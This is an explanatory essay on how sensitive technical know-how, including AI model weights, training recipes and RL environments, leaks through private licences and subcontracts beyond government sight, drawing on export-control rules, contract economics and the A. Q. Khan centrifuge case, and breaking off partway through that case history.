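# How sensitive technology leaks through know-how contracts that governments do not see

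## Know-how, contracts and what governments can see

Know-how is the practical technical knowledge needed to make something work, such as settings, recipes, drawings, the order of the steps and the mistakes to avoid. It may be written down or only in people's heads. Firms seldom publish it. They pass it to one another under private contracts, and they don't have to tell any authority the terms of most of these contracts, or even that they exist.

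In an invented example, a firm has worked out how to line pumps so that strong acids do not corrode them. It licenses the process to a manufacturer in another country, sends drawings and a manual, and lends two engineers for three months to teach the manufacturer's staff. The manufacturer hands part of the work to a subcontractor, which needs the manual and some training to do it. A year later the subcontractor sells a copy of the manual, and a few weeks of its foreman's time, to a buyer the licensor has never heard of. The buyer may make fertiliser, or may want to handle the ingredients of nerve agents. Nobody told the licensor or either government about the sale, so they cannot tell which.

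The failure here is usually called onward transfer. The first recipient passed the knowledge to someone else, who passed it on again.

### Know-how, trade secrets and patents

Tacit knowledge is the part of know-how that people learn by practice or from another person and find hard to write down, such as how a lining should look before it goes into the oven. It is harder to transfer than a manual, which anyone can copy, so buyers pay for a foreman's help as well as the documents. It is also harder to control by law, because a firm can demand its documents back but not a former employee's experience.

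"Trade secret" is a legal category that only partly overlaps with know-how. It can include a customer list, which is not know-how, but it excludes know-how that a whole industry shares. According to a guide from WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, information usually qualifies if it is not generally known or readily accessible to people who deal with that kind of information, has commercial value because it is secret, and has a holder who takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. These conditions come from Article 39 of TRIPS, the agreement on intellectual property that binds all members of the World Trade Organization. Sharing the information with a few business partners under a promise of confidentiality does not end its legal secrecy, so the pump firm could license several manufacturers and still hold a trade secret.

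No office registers or examines trade secrets, and the holder has to prove that a secret exists only if a dispute reaches court. This is cheap and quick for businesses, but it leaves governments with no file to consult. Undisclosed know-how, which its holder keeps secret and passes on only under private agreement, is therefore usually invisible to the state as well as to the public.

Trade secret protection has limits that matter for leaks. According to WIPO, it covers dishonest ways of getting or using a secret but gives no monopoly over the information itself. A competitor may discover the same thing independently, and may generally take apart a product on the market to learn how it works. Employees may take their general skill and experience to the next job. A third party who did not know that someone had betrayed a secret, and was not grossly negligent in failing to know, usually commits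 no wrong by acquiring it. If the subcontractor lies convincingly about where the manual came from, the buyer may therefore have broken no trade secret law. Countries differ on whether such a buyer may keep using the secret after learning the truth.

To get a patent, an inventor describes the invention in an application, which the patent office publishes. In return, the inventor can stop others from using the invention for a limited term, generally twenty years, even if they came up with it on their own. A trade secret can last indefinitely, but it ends once the information becomes known in the trade. A product design is hard to keep secret if a buyer can work it out by taking the product apart, while a manufacturing process can stay inside the factory. Many firms patent an invention but keep the details of running it at scale secret. A reader of the patent often cannot run the process from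 the text alone, so technology licences commonly bundle patent rights with secret know-how.

### The contracts that carry it

A know-how contract is any agreement under which one party gives another technical knowledge or help in using it. The main types differ in what the first party provides.

| Contract | What passes under it |
|---|---|
| Licence | Permission to use a process, design or AI model, often with the manuals, drawings or files |
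| Joint venture | Know-how that each partner brings to a company they own together, and daily contact between their staff |
| Technical assistance or consulting | Instruction, training and the time of experienced people |
| Research contract | Methods, data and results from work that one party pays for, including what failed |
| Data supply | Datasets or simulated tasks that a vendor builds to the customer's order |
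| Confidentiality agreement | No knowledge by itself, but a promise about the knowledge that one side is about to show the other |
| Terms of service | Use of a running service, under rules that the provider sets |

A know-how deal usually starts with a confidentiality agreement. The seller risks losing the secret by revealing it to a stranger, and the buyer will not pay for something it has not seen, so the buyer agrees to keep the secret before seeing it. If talks then fail, the would-be buyer still knows what it was shown.

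Technical assistance is the type closest to tacit knowledge. An older wording of US export rules, reproduced in Buffalo State's *Applicable regulatory agencies*, describes it as instruction, skills training, working knowledge and consulting services. People in a joint venture provide much the same assistance every working day without invoicing for it.

WIPO's advice on managing secrets includes an example that resembles the pump case. Company A licenses a secret process to manufacturer B, and an employee of B discloses it to outsiders, on purpose or by accident. B could be liable to A, which gives B a reason to be careful with its staff. But the outsiders never signed the licence and owe A nothing under it, which is one reason contracts are poor at containing leaks.

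### What counts as know-how in AI

A trained AI model consists largely of its weights, the numbers learned in training. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's consent or knowledge. The weights are as much a finished product as a piece of know-how, and they can be copied perfectly.

Besides the weights, a developer has the training code and what engineers call the recipe, which covers the choice and order of data, the settings, and the shortcuts that save computing power. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), a paper on how states might police limits on AI research, treats such algorithmic secrets as something to protect alongside data, but acknowledges that they are often small pieces of knowledge and hard to secure. An engineer might explain one in a short conversation. Records of failed attempts are also sensitive.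 WIPO notes that knowledge of what does not work can qualify as a trade secret because a competitor who has it can avoid the same failures, and in AI a failure can be a very expensive training run.

Training data used to be mostly text from the internet, but much of the valuable material today is made to order. One example is the RL environment, a simulated task with automatic scoring that developers use to train a model by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. In *America Must Protect Its Training Data*, an essay arguing for limits on selling such material, Dagher (2026) lists the parts of an environment: the software in which the model acts, a set of tasks, and the checks that decide whether it has succeeded. For one recent set of tests, the vendor Mercor assembled 256 professionals with an average of nearly 13 years' experience, who each spent five to ten days building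 simulated firms with internal files and working software. Dagher cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that a faithful copy of a workplace chat program costs about $300,000.

Customers pay for the vendor's know-how as well as the files. Dagher says that AI developers test their models, find what the models still cannot do, and return to the vendor for more material, and that years of this have concentrated know-how in a few suppliers. Such a vendor learns where its customers' models are weak and how to fix them. Only its contracts and its own discretion stop it from using this knowledge on the next customer's order. Customers evidently care who else gets the material, since environments sold exclusively sell for four to five times as much as others.

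Two other kinds of AI know-how, evaluation methods and staff experience, get less attention. Developers use evaluations to learn what a model can do and whether it is safe, but someone else can use a test for a dangerous skill to train a model towards that skill. Staff experience, the sense of when a training run is going wrong, is ordinary tacit knowledge.

Most customers use a model through a programming interface (API), which lets their software send requests to the provider's computers and receive answers while the model's weights stay with the provider. Know-how can still leak through the answers. A customer who collects enough of them can copy some of the model's abilities by training another model on them, which is called distillation. The only contract involved may be the terms of service that the customer clicked to accept.

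### Where a state may see a transfer

An export control is a law that requires government permission before listed goods, software or technology go to certain places, people or uses. It can cover conversation and teaching. US rules define technology as the information necessary to develop, produce, use or repair an item, and DTSA's *Technology Definitions*, a page from the Pentagon office that reviews such exports, includes spoken communication and whatever a person can learn by looking. In the pump case, the manual, the engineers' lessons and a factory tour could count as technology.

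An export can happen without anyone crossing a border. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls on civilian and dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses. Under its *§ 734.13 Export*, releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States is a deemed export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. *Deemed Export*, guidance from the US national laboratory SLAC for its own staff, gives everyday examples such as letting a colleague read specifications, talking, and giving hands-on training with controlled equipment.

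These controls do not cover most published knowledge. Under *§ 734.7 Published* in the eCFR, the online version of US federal regulations, the export rules stop applying to unclassified technology and software once the public can get them without restrictions on passing them further, for instance from a library, an open conference or a website. Files ready to run on a machine that makes firearms are an exception, as is some encryption software, so lawmakers have been willing to control published material when they thought it dangerous enough. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.10 Patents and standards-related activity* exempts what a published patent contains. Fundamental research is also exempt if the researchers intend to publish and have accepted no restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. But under the Bureau's *§ 734.8 “Technology” or “software” that arises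 during, or results from, fundamental research*, results can come back under the rules once a researcher, institution or company decides to keep them proprietary.

Keeping know-how secret therefore makes it subject to the law but also hides it from the government. The government learns of a transfer mainly when the exporter applies for a licence, which the exporter does only after judging that the item, the recipient or the use requires one.

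Governments commonly learn of technology transfers in three other ways, each of which depends on an event that a know-how contract need not involve. One is investment review, which screens company purchases for security risks and starts from a change of ownership or control. The Chinese magazine article *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026) describes the case of Manus, a maker of AI agents that moved its headquarters and core staff from China to Singapore in 2025. The American technology company Meta announced that it would buy Manus for $2 billion to $2.5 billion, and Chinese ministries began an investigation within two weeks. The review office ordered the parties to undo the purchase in April 2026, and Manus declared itself independent again in August. A sale of that size is hard to hide, but if Manus had only licensed its methods and lent some engineers, there would have been no change of owner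 to review.

A patent filing shows an invention to the government before the public sees it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, cites the US Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, under which the government can order an applicant to keep an invention secret. A firm that prefers secrecy from the start files nothing, so the government does not learn of its invention this way. Public procurement lets a government question its suppliers about their subcontractors and methods, but only about what it is buying.

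The pump process could escape all four. The lining might not be on a control list, or the licensor might honestly misread the list, and nobody buys a company, files a patent or sells to a ministry. Even an export licence for the original deal would show officials the manufacturer but not the subcontractor's customer. Controls can formally cover onward transfers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule about AI chips, covers re-exports and transfers within a foreign country as well as the first shipment. But know-how can move without any goods passing through a port, so such a rule depends on the subcontractor knowing about it and choosing to comply. Some countries also require the parties to report or register technology contracts.

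With AI, it is also unclear which kinds of access count as a transfer. 谢 and 黄 (2026) report in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* that under the draft controls of China's commerce ministry, installing a restricted model on computers abroad would be a technology export, while letting foreigners use it through an API or an app would not. This test is workable for weights, but it leaves distillation through the API to be governed by the provider's terms of service.

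### Secret, unlawful, harmful

People who worry about technology leaks often fail to distinguish between secret, unlawful and harmful transfers. A transfer is secret if the public and the government do not know of it. It is unlawful if it breaks a contract, trade secret law or an export control. It is harmful to security if it gives a malevolent third party the means to do serious damage. A malevolent third party is someone outside the original contract who obtains the knowledge and intends serious harm.

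A transfer can be secret, unlawful or harmful without being all three. The original pump licence was secret, lawful and, as far as anyone knows, harmless, like most commercial contracts. If the subcontractor broke its promises by selling the manual to a rival pump maker, the sale was secret and unlawful, and the licensor lost money, but nobody is in danger. If instead the manufacturer forgot to bind the subcontractor to secrecy, the lining was not on any control list, and the buyer was a weapons programme, the sale may have been lawful, but it is the one a government would most want to have seen. A developer that publishes a model's weights does so openly and usually lawfully, but some of the people who download them may intend harm.

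The distinction matters because the available evidence tends to bear on only one of the three. For example, a court that finds a breach of confidence has found dishonesty towards the owner of the secret, without asking what the recipient planned to do with it.

Nationality is an especially poor substitute for that question. The deemed export rule depends on an engineer's citizenship or residency, not their intentions. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, describe a US order of June 2026 that required the AI developer Anthropic to obtain licences before giving any foreign person access to its two most advanced models. The company could not quickly tell foreign users from domestic ones, so it switched the models off for everyone, including allied governments. There is a case for such rules, because officials can check a person's passport but not their intentions, and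 a hostile state may be able to force a well-meaning firm to hand over what it knows. But these rules also restrict many harmless people, and the deemed export rule does not cover citizens who mean harm.

Showing malevolence takes more specific evidence of who obtained the knowledge, what they meant to do with it, and whether it gave them an ability they would otherwise have lacked. The fact that a recipient is foreign or a competitor establishes none of these. The Chinese ministry names "non-state actors or malicious entities" among those it fears might obtain AI tools for writing malicious code, a description that fits domestic criminal gangs as well as foreign ones.

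## Theory: why a contract protects its parties better than the public

The pump licensor's contract with its manufacturer in the invented example may have been carefully drafted, but such a contract can protect the licensor fairly well and still leave everyone else exposed. Economists and lawyers worked out most of the reasons decades ago, starting from one way that information differs from other goods for sale.

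### Why the buyer has to see the secret

Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, concluded that competitive markets would probably put too few resources into invention. One reason is that buyers cannot tell what information is worth before they have it, and no longer need to pay once they do. *Conditional Recall* (2025), which proposes a technical way round this paradox, gives the example of an American agent who wants to sell the KGB a list of other agents' names. The KGB won't buy names it has not checked, but has no reason to pay once it has read them.

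Arrow wrote that the paradox would disappear if sellers could keep firm property rights in the use of what they reveal, but he doubted that any law could go that far. Anyone who uses information productively reveals some of it, staff take it with them when they change jobs, and it is very hard to say where one item ends and a similar one begins. A single buyer can also destroy the seller's monopoly by copying the information at almost no cost.

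Stephenson, Miller and colleagues (2025) model the seller's problem in *NDAI Agreements*. In an example with invented figures, an idea is worth $10 million with an investor's backing and $5 million without it. Because the investor can take whatever the inventor reveals and pay nothing, the inventor reveals nothing and settles for $5 million. The other $5 million is never created. A confidentiality agreement is meant to make disclosure safe, but it works only after the idea has been misused, and the inventor must then notice the misuse, collect evidence and sue. Stephenson and colleagues propose that two AI agents inspect the idea and bargain over it inside secure hardware, which deletes everything if they cannot agree. If the agents split the extra $5 million evenly, the inventor ends up with $7.5 million and the investor with $2.5 million.

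This is an ingenious answer to Arrow's paradox, but it does not prevent onward transfer. Once the agents agree, the hardware releases the idea to the buyer, who can then pass it on like any other licensee. The paradox is a problem between buyer and seller, and they can solve it completely without making anyone else safer.

In terms of efficiency, Arrow also saw an advantage in leaks, because once information exists, everyone should be able to use it. That reasoning works for a better way of making fertiliser, but not for know-how that helps someone handle the ingredients of nerve agents, where the owner's lost sales may be the smallest part of the damage.

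### What the contract leaves out

Economists call a contract incomplete if it does not say what the parties must do in every circumstance that turns out to matter. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) takes it as widely accepted that complete contracts are generally infeasible. Know-how contracts are probably more incomplete than most. A licence can forbid the manufacturer to copy the manual, but its drafter will struggle to describe what a foreman may do with his ability to recognise a good lining. A clause limiting the process to peaceful uses is easy to write but hard to enforce, because the licensor has to find out what happens in a factory it does not own, and the same know-how serves both peaceful and non-peaceful uses.

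The gaps also follow a pattern. Negotiators spend their time on what could cost them money, such as royalties, sales territories and competing products. Neither side pays under the contract for harm to outsiders, so neither has much reason to draft terms that address it.

Even a perfectly drafted contract binds only the people who made it, a rule that lawyers call privity. The licensor therefore has no contract claim against the subcontractor's customer, and the people whom leaked know-how might injure generally cannot sue on the licence or make the licensor enforce it. The licensor may forgive a breach or settle it quietly. It may even offer the offender a licence, which WIPO lists as an option in its advice to holders of secrets, while warning that a cheap licence would encourage others to steal first. The parties could give the government a right to enforce the contract, but that would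 invite scrutiny for no commercial return.

Trade secret law fills part of the gap, because it also covers outsiders who knowingly acquire a secret disclosed in breach of confidence. *International Transfer of Trade Secrets* (de Werra, 2013) describes a case in which Amsted, an American maker of cast steel railway wheels, licensed a secret process to Datong, a Chinese foundry. TianRui, a Chinese competitor, failed to get a licence from Amsted, then hired nine Datong employees who had promised to keep the process secret. Amsted complained to the US International Trade Commission, which can bar imports but cannot award damages. In 2011 a federal appeals court upheld the Commission's power to act, although the misappropriation had taken place entirely in China. The remedy had some force because TianRui's wheels were entering the American market. An import ban would not affect a buyer that wanted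 a process for its own use and had nothing to export.

Remedies also arrive late. Vecellio Segate (2020), in *Securitizing Innovation to Protect Trade Secrets Between “the East” and “the West”*, objects that courts treat secrets as rights they can restore, when a stolen secret is gone for good. This overstates the problem for businesses, since damages can replace lost profits and an injunction can keep a thief's products off the market, though De Werra thinks it uncertain whether TRIPS requires courts to grant an injunction once disclosure has ended the secrecy. The objection does seem right about public safety, because whoever learned the process still knows it after the court awards damages, and the damages compensate the licensor rather than the public put at risk.

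### When leaking pays

A recipient who cares only about money gains by leaking when

G > p × min(D, A)

Here G is the gain from the leak, and p is the chance that the licensor detects it and obtains an enforceable judgment. D is the damages a court would award, A is the assets the court could reach, and min(D, A) is the smaller of the two.

The right-hand side comes from Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell 1983), a firm deciding how careful to be multiplies the chance of an accident by the chance of a lawsuit and by the smaller of the harm and its own assets. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) gives a simpler example, in which someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000. Lawyers call such a person judgment proof. Shavell had accidents in mind, and selling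 a secret is deliberate, but the seller's assets limit the penalty in the same way.

The figures in the rest of this section are illustrative. Suppose someone offers the recipient of a secret process $20 million for it. The chance of detection and an enforceable judgment is 0.3. A court would award $100 million, but it could reach only $30 million of the recipient's assets. The expected penalty is therefore 0.3 × $30 million, or $9 million, and the recipient gains an average of $11 million by leaking. If the licensor's lawyers wrote damages of $1 billion into the contract, the expected penalty would still be $9 million, because the court could still reach only $30 million.

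The leak remains profitable even if the court can also seize the $20 million that the recipient earned from the sale. Reachable assets rise to $50 million and the expected penalty to $15 million, which is less than the gain. If the court cannot seize those earnings, the leak becomes unprofitable only if p rises above two thirds or the recipient has more than about $67 million to lose. A cautious recipient might hold back at lower values of either, since this condition ignores any dislike of risk.

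A p of 0.3 is not especially pessimistic. WIPO points out that misappropriation happens in secret, often with no sign that the holder has lost anything. If a licensor notices 60% of leaks, can prove 70% of those, and wins an enforceable judgment on 70% of the ones it can prove, p is 0.29. Some licensors will not sue even when they have proof, because of the expense or the publicity, or because a trial might expose the secret further. Court records are needed to establish how often real claimants win and collect. In theory, a low p and a low A need different remedies, because better detection can bring more defendants to court but does not help when they cannot pay. *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, by Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, therefore separates the "disappearing defendant", whom nobody brings to court, from the defendant who appears and cannot pay.

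The same shortfall leads even honest recipients to spend too little on security. Suppose that spending x million dollars on security reduces the chance of a leak to 1/(1 + x), and that a leak does $100 million of harm. A recipient who expected to pay for all of the harm would spend $9 million on security, leaving a 10% chance of a leak. A recipient who expects to pay only $9 million for a leak, as in the example above, would spend $2 million, leaving a 33% chance.

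### The licensor's own arithmetic

A leak injures the licensor, but the licensor chose to make the deal and may have chosen rationally. Suppose the fee is $10 million, the chance of a leak is 5%, and a leak would do $40 million of harm to the licensor and $2 billion to the public. The licensor's expected loss is 5% of $40 million, or $2 million, which is well below the fee. The expected loss to everyone, including the licensor, is 5% of $2.04 billion, or $102 million. The fee only moves money from one party to the other, so this loss should be compared with the value the licence creates. The deal leaves the public better off only if that value exceeds $102 million.

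This result depends heavily on who gets the leaked know-how. The calculation assumes that every leak reaches someone able and willing to do $2 billion of damage, but most leaks presumably reach a competitor who wants to sell pumps. If one leak in ten reaches a malevolent third party, the total expected loss falls to $12 million. If one in twenty does, the loss falls to $7 million, and a licence that creates $10 million of value is worth more than it puts at risk. People who argue that private contracts are dangerous therefore need evidence about that fraction, which a count of breaches doesn't provide.

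The interests of a contract's parties and the public often align. A firm with $40 million at stake in a secret will guard it to protect that money, which also protects the public. But this protection lasts only as long as the secret has commercial value. Once a better lining comes on the market, the licensor may stop caring who has the old one, even though it works just as well as before for handling nerve agent ingredients.

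Legislators could try to make the licensor take harm to the public into account by making it liable for that harm. But victims would have to trace their injury back through several recipients of the technology to one licence, and they could recover no more than the licensor's assets. In Shavell's example, an electric utility worth $100 million builds a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses, but the utility can lose only its $100 million. Compulsory insurance is the usual proposal for raising this limit. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) argues that insurers could improve safety among the developers of the most advanced AI, but only under a narrow mandate for catastrophic risks, preferably with one specialised insurer covering the few large firms. Trout, who works for a company that underwrites AI risks, also says that such an insurer is unlikely to emerge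 without government intervention.

Arrow observed that fire insurance weakens the motive to prevent fires. In an extreme case in Shavell's model, customers take no care at all because full cover is compulsory and insurers cannot observe how careful they are. This problem bears directly on leaks, because an insurer will find it much harder to check what an engineer says over dinner than whether a factory has sprinklers.

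The risk of a leak also grows with the number of contracts. Suppose a developer shares a method with 20 recipients, each with an independent 2% chance of leaking it in a given year. The chance of at least one leak is about 33% in a single year (1 − 0.98^20) and about 87% over five years. If each recipient brings in two subcontractors with the same chance of leaking, 60 parties hold the method, though the developer may know of only 20, and the chance of a leak in a single year rises to about 70%.

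Leaks may not be independent. If all the recipients use the same insecure software, their leaks will tend to happen together, which makes a year with no leak more likely but a bad year much worse. Either way, each of the 20 contracts looked safe to the people who signed it, and one leak is enough to spread the method if it is easy to copy.

### Waiting for harm, or checking first

Instead of leaving the parties to sue after a leak, a public authority can set conditions before the transfer. In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1983) names four factors that decide between liability and regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether the person who causes harm could pay for it, whether that person would be sued, and what each system costs to run. For dangerous know-how, the factors of payment and lawsuits clearly favour regulation. Cost favours liability, because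 most know-how contracts are harmless and an authority would have to review a great many to find the dangerous ones.

Regulation is difficult in Shavell's basic model because each firm knows how much harm it might do, while the regulator knows only how the risks are spread across the industry. The regulator therefore has to set one standard for every firm, and the best one is the level of care that suits a firm of average risk. Safe firms then take too much care and dangerous firms too little. A rule written for the average know-how licence would likewise be needlessly strict for the fertiliser maker and too lax for a supplier whose process is useful for chemical weapons.

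Shavell then extends the model so that each side knows something the other does not, which fits the pump case better. The licensor knows what the process can do, and an intelligence agency may know that the customer asking about it is buying for a weapons programme, so neither can judge the transfer alone. A government that never sees such contracts is in a worse position than Shavell's regulator, because it may not even know how the risks are distributed. Telling the authorities about a transfer could therefore be useful even if they had no power to forbid it.

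Shavell's main conclusion is that regulation and liability usually work best together. The regulator can then set a lower standard, because the threat of a lawsuit will lead the riskier firms to go beyond it. But if suits are rare enough, or firms' assets small enough, no firm goes beyond the standard and liability adds nothing.

There is a respectable case for relying on lawsuits instead of regulation. Under the negligence rule, courts examine behaviour only when harm has occurred, which makes the rule cheaper to enforce than regulation (Shavell 2012). *Product Safety Regulation and the Law of Torts*, published by the US National Academies, also favours lawsuits for events of very low probability, but favours regulation where the firms responsible are too poor to pay. A catastrophic leak meets both conditions, because it is improbable and would do more harm than the firm responsible could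 pay for. Inability to pay seems to matter more here, since the savings on enforcement are small if lawsuits fail to prevent harm that runs to billions.

Schwartzstein and Shleifer worry instead that, because courts and regulators both make mistakes, the fear of a mistaken judgment can stop a firm from doing something useful whose benefits go mostly to others. They argue that regulation should sometimes replace litigation altogether. If this were applied to know-how, a licensor who cleared a transfer with the authorities would no longer need to fear a lawsuit over it. That would encourage useful licensing, but it would also mean relying entirely on the officials' judgement.

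### Reputation and repeated dealing

Most business relationships are ongoing, but the deterrence condition assumes that the recipient will never need the licensor again. In Macaulay's 1963 study, *Non-Contractual Relations in Business*, firms often settled disputes without referring to the contract because they wanted to keep trading and protect their reputations. Critics objected that the study lacked a proper sample and statistics. In the *Stone Soup Mini-Course*, a series of online posts about the article, Macaulay replies that many researchers have since found something similar in very different places.

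Reputation can reverse the earlier result. Suppose that future business with the licensor and its associates is worth $40 million to the recipient, and that there is a 40% chance they will suspect a leak. They can stop doing business with the recipient on suspicion alone, without a court judgment. A recipient that leaks now expects to lose $16 million in business on top of the $9 million legal penalty. The total of $25 million exceeds the $20 million gain, so the recipient keeps the secret.

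This is the best of the replies, and it probably explains why most know-how stays roughly where its owners put it. But a firm that is about to close, or to lose the contract anyway, has no future business to protect, and an employee who sells a file doesn't bear the firm's loss of reputation. Good relations can also harm the public, because a licensor that values a partner, or fears embarrassment in front of its other customers, has good reason to deal with a leak quietly and not tell the government.

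Partners can also give each other something to lose. In *Credible Commitments*, Williamson (1983) compares these mutual safeguards to an exchange of hostages. Two firms might hold each other's secrets, or both might build equipment that is useless outside the partnership. A cash bond has a similar effect. If the recipient's parent company puts up another $50 million, reachable assets rise to $80 million and the expected penalty to $24 million, which is enough to deter the $20 million leak. Willingness to post the bond also suggests that the recipient is not planning to leak, because a leak would put that money at risk.

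Minimum requirements of this kind exclude people who would have behaved well. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that they can keep out parties with few assets who ought to take part, and a small research firm is an obvious example. The bond also belongs to the partners, who can release it whenever it suits them both. In his Nobel lecture, Williamson describes governance as a way of reducing conflict and realising mutual gain, by which he means gain for the people in the transaction.

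### What the clauses can do

Lawyers can use many clauses to protect know-how, and each affects a different part of the deterrence condition. The last column below concerns a recipient who has decided to leak and is prepared for a lawsuit.

| Clause | What it changes | If the recipient accepts being sued |
|---|---|---|
| Promise of secrecy, ban on onward transfer | Creates D, which might otherwise be zero | Fails |
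| Very high agreed damages | D | Fails, and deters nobody once D exceeds A |
| Bond, deposit or parent company guarantee | A, and also p if a neutral party holds the money | Fails if the buyer of the secret covers the loss |
| Agreed court or arbitrator | p, by making a judgment easier to enforce | Fails |
| Audits, access logs, individually marked copies | p, by making detection likelier | Does not deter, but may give early warning |
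| Right to terminate | The value of future dealings | Stops further deliveries only |
| Duty to bind subcontractors to the same terms | Gives a claim against the next holder | Fails, since the recipient can ignore it |
| Return or destruction of documents | G, if the recipient obeys | Fails |
| Security standards | The chance of theft or accident | Stops outside thieves, not the recipient |
| Staged or partial disclosure | G | Works for whatever the licensor never hands over |

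Clauses deter leaks better in combination than alone. An audit right that raises p from 0.3 to 0.5 brings the expected penalty to only $15 million, which is still too low to deter a leak. Adding a $15 million bond raises it to 0.5 × $45 million, or $22.5 million, which makes the leak unprofitable. Security standards deserve more attention than they get, since many leaks can happen even when the recipient is loyal. Vecellio Segate argues that the law should require a cybersecurity clause in every licence that includes know-how, because the collective damage from a theft can far exceed the owner's loss.

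Staged disclosure is less protective than it sounds. Suppose the licensor releases the process in five parts, each of which adds $4 million to what a buyer would pay. After two parts, the recipient holds secrets worth $8 million and faces an expected penalty of $9 million, so it keeps them secret. After three parts, it holds secrets worth $12 million, and leaking becomes profitable. The stages usefully give the licensor time to watch the recipient, but a patient recipient can comply fully until it receives the part that makes leaking profitable.

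Some recipients do not respond to p, D or A. A shell company has no assets to lose. A firm protected by a hostile state may never face an enforceable judgment, or the state may pay its damages. Someone who wants the know-how for an attack is not comparing sums of money, so an expected penalty of $9 million is at most one more expense. These recipients matter most for security, and the licensor's only dependable protection against them is to withhold part of the know-how. The pump firm could line the pumps itself and sell them finished, and an AI developer can let customers use a model without giving them the weights. Licensors often dislike this, because customers pay more for the whole process and may refuse to depend on a supplier for a vital step.

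When the threat of losing their assets would not deter people, Shavell's last resort is criminal punishment, notably prison. Private parties cannot write a prison term into a licence, so they depend on the state to provide one. De Werra notes that TRIPS requires criminal penalties for wilful trademark counterfeiting and copyright piracy on a commercial scale, but not for betraying a secret.

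## Case histories: sensitive know-how that moved under ordinary contracts

If the theory is right, contracts should fail mainly with people who do not care about paying damages, and the firms involved should be slow to report leaks. Both happened when centrifuge designs passed from a Dutch laboratory to Pakistan and, a quarter of a century later, to Libya. In three other cases, nobody has shown that the recipients meant serious harm, but know-how still moved under contracts in ways governments were not monitoring.

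### Khan and the Urenco subcontractor

Urenco is a British, Dutch and German group that enriches uranium in gas centrifuges, fast-spinning machines whose product can be used in a power station or, if enriched much further, in a bomb. The three governments set it up by treaty and kept the designs secret. Its Dutch partner, UCN, subcontracted work to FDO, an engineering laboratory in Amsterdam, which hired Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, in May 1972. In a Commons debate recorded in Hansard (1979), an MP named Whitney defended Urenco by saying that Khan had never worked for it. This was true, as Khan had reached the designs through his job at the subcontractor.

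Khan first visited the enrichment plant at Almelo in his first week at work, according to *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* (Laufer, Carnegie Endowment, 2005). He had no official clearance to go there, but his employers consented, and he went many times. Late in 1974 UCN gave him the more advanced German designs to translate into Dutch, and he had unsupervised access to them for 16 days. According to *Part 1* (2021), a summary of a British government file, FDO also let him take documents home, where his wife helped to translate them. Someone saw him in the production area carrying a writing pad.

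The governments should have known about all this, because the treaty required all three to agree before a national of another country could see such information. The Dutch did not ask their partners, and a security officer who had failed to inform the joint commission later had to retire. The British file says in one passage that Khan was cleared only for "restricted" documents and in another that he was cleared for secret ones. Officials also made the more basic mistake of assuming that anyone with a security clearance could see material useful for making nuclear weapons. Clearance vetting was not designed to stop such weapons from spreading.

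India tested a nuclear device on 18 May 1974, and in September Khan wrote to Pakistan's prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, offering his services. By Laufer's dates, UCN gave him the German designs after he had volunteered. It is less clear when he began collecting information. The British file records no grounds for thinking he was gathering it for Pakistan between 1972 and 1974, but Laufer says Dutch intelligence watched him from soon after he arrived, because he kept asking about matters outside his own projects.

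The whistleblower Frits Veerman, a technical photographer at FDO and a colleague of Khan's, also noticed. The Dutch Interior Ministry's *Onderzoek benadeling Veerman* (2021), an inquiry into how the state had treated him, reconstructs what he did. In mid-1975, Khan asked Veerman to photograph centrifuge drawings at Khan's home. Veerman telephoned FDO's parent company anonymously twice that year but got no further than a director's secretary. He gave the parent company's management a full account only in September 1976, nine months after Khan had left the country. In 1977 he showed FDO's management a letter in which Khan asked for photographs of classified items. Veerman later told Dutch intelligence officers that a director had asked him for the letter, saying it would be dangerous for FDO if the police got hold of it and that it would be better to burn it.

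Veerman refused to hand the letter over. That October FDO applied for permission to dismiss him, citing a shortage of work, and he lost his job in July 1978. The national ombudsman concluded in 1986 that the dismissal was not directly connected with what he told the intelligence service, but the Dutch whistleblowers' authority has since found it likely that his reports played a part in it. If his account of the letter is accurate, FDO was clearly protecting itself at the public's expense.

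FDO moved Khan off enrichment work in October 1975. On 15 December he left for Pakistan with copied blueprints and contact details for nearly 100 companies that supplied centrifuge parts and materials. The list of suppliers may have been as valuable as the drawings, because he could use it to find companies able to make what the drawings showed. From Pakistan he kept asking Urenco's staff and contractors for information, and Pakistani buyers obtained inverters, which control centrifuge motors, and 6,200 steel tubes. Pakistan first enriched uranium in April 1978.

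It is hard to say how much of this Pakistan owed to Khan. The Dutch government's 1980 report to parliament did not find that he had deliberately taken secret data, according to Kernenergie in Nederland, a Dutch online archive on nuclear power. But it found it plausible that Pakistan had obtained sensitive knowledge through him and had saved considerable time in setting up a pilot plant. The government's internal report of 1979 went further, concluding that Khan had been able to gather everything FDO knew about centrifuges, according to Argos (2005), a radio programme that obtained a copy. That probably included the 4M, a very advanced design at the time. Parliament did not receive the full text of the internal report until 2005.

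Criminal punishment, the last resort where damages do not deter, achieved very little here. In November 1983 an Amsterdam court sentenced Khan in his absence to four years in prison for trying to obtain secret information. An appeal court overturned the conviction in 1985 because nobody could show that he had received the summons, and prosecutors decided in 1986 not to try again. Courts had acquitted FDO in 1984 after an investigation that, its lawyer recalled, concerned parts it had sent to Pakistan at Khan's request. Henk Slebos, a Dutch friend and business partner of Khan's, got 12 months in prison in 1985 for illegal exports, but an appeal court reduced this to a suspended sentence and a fine. He went on trading, and by January 2006 a court had convicted him again.

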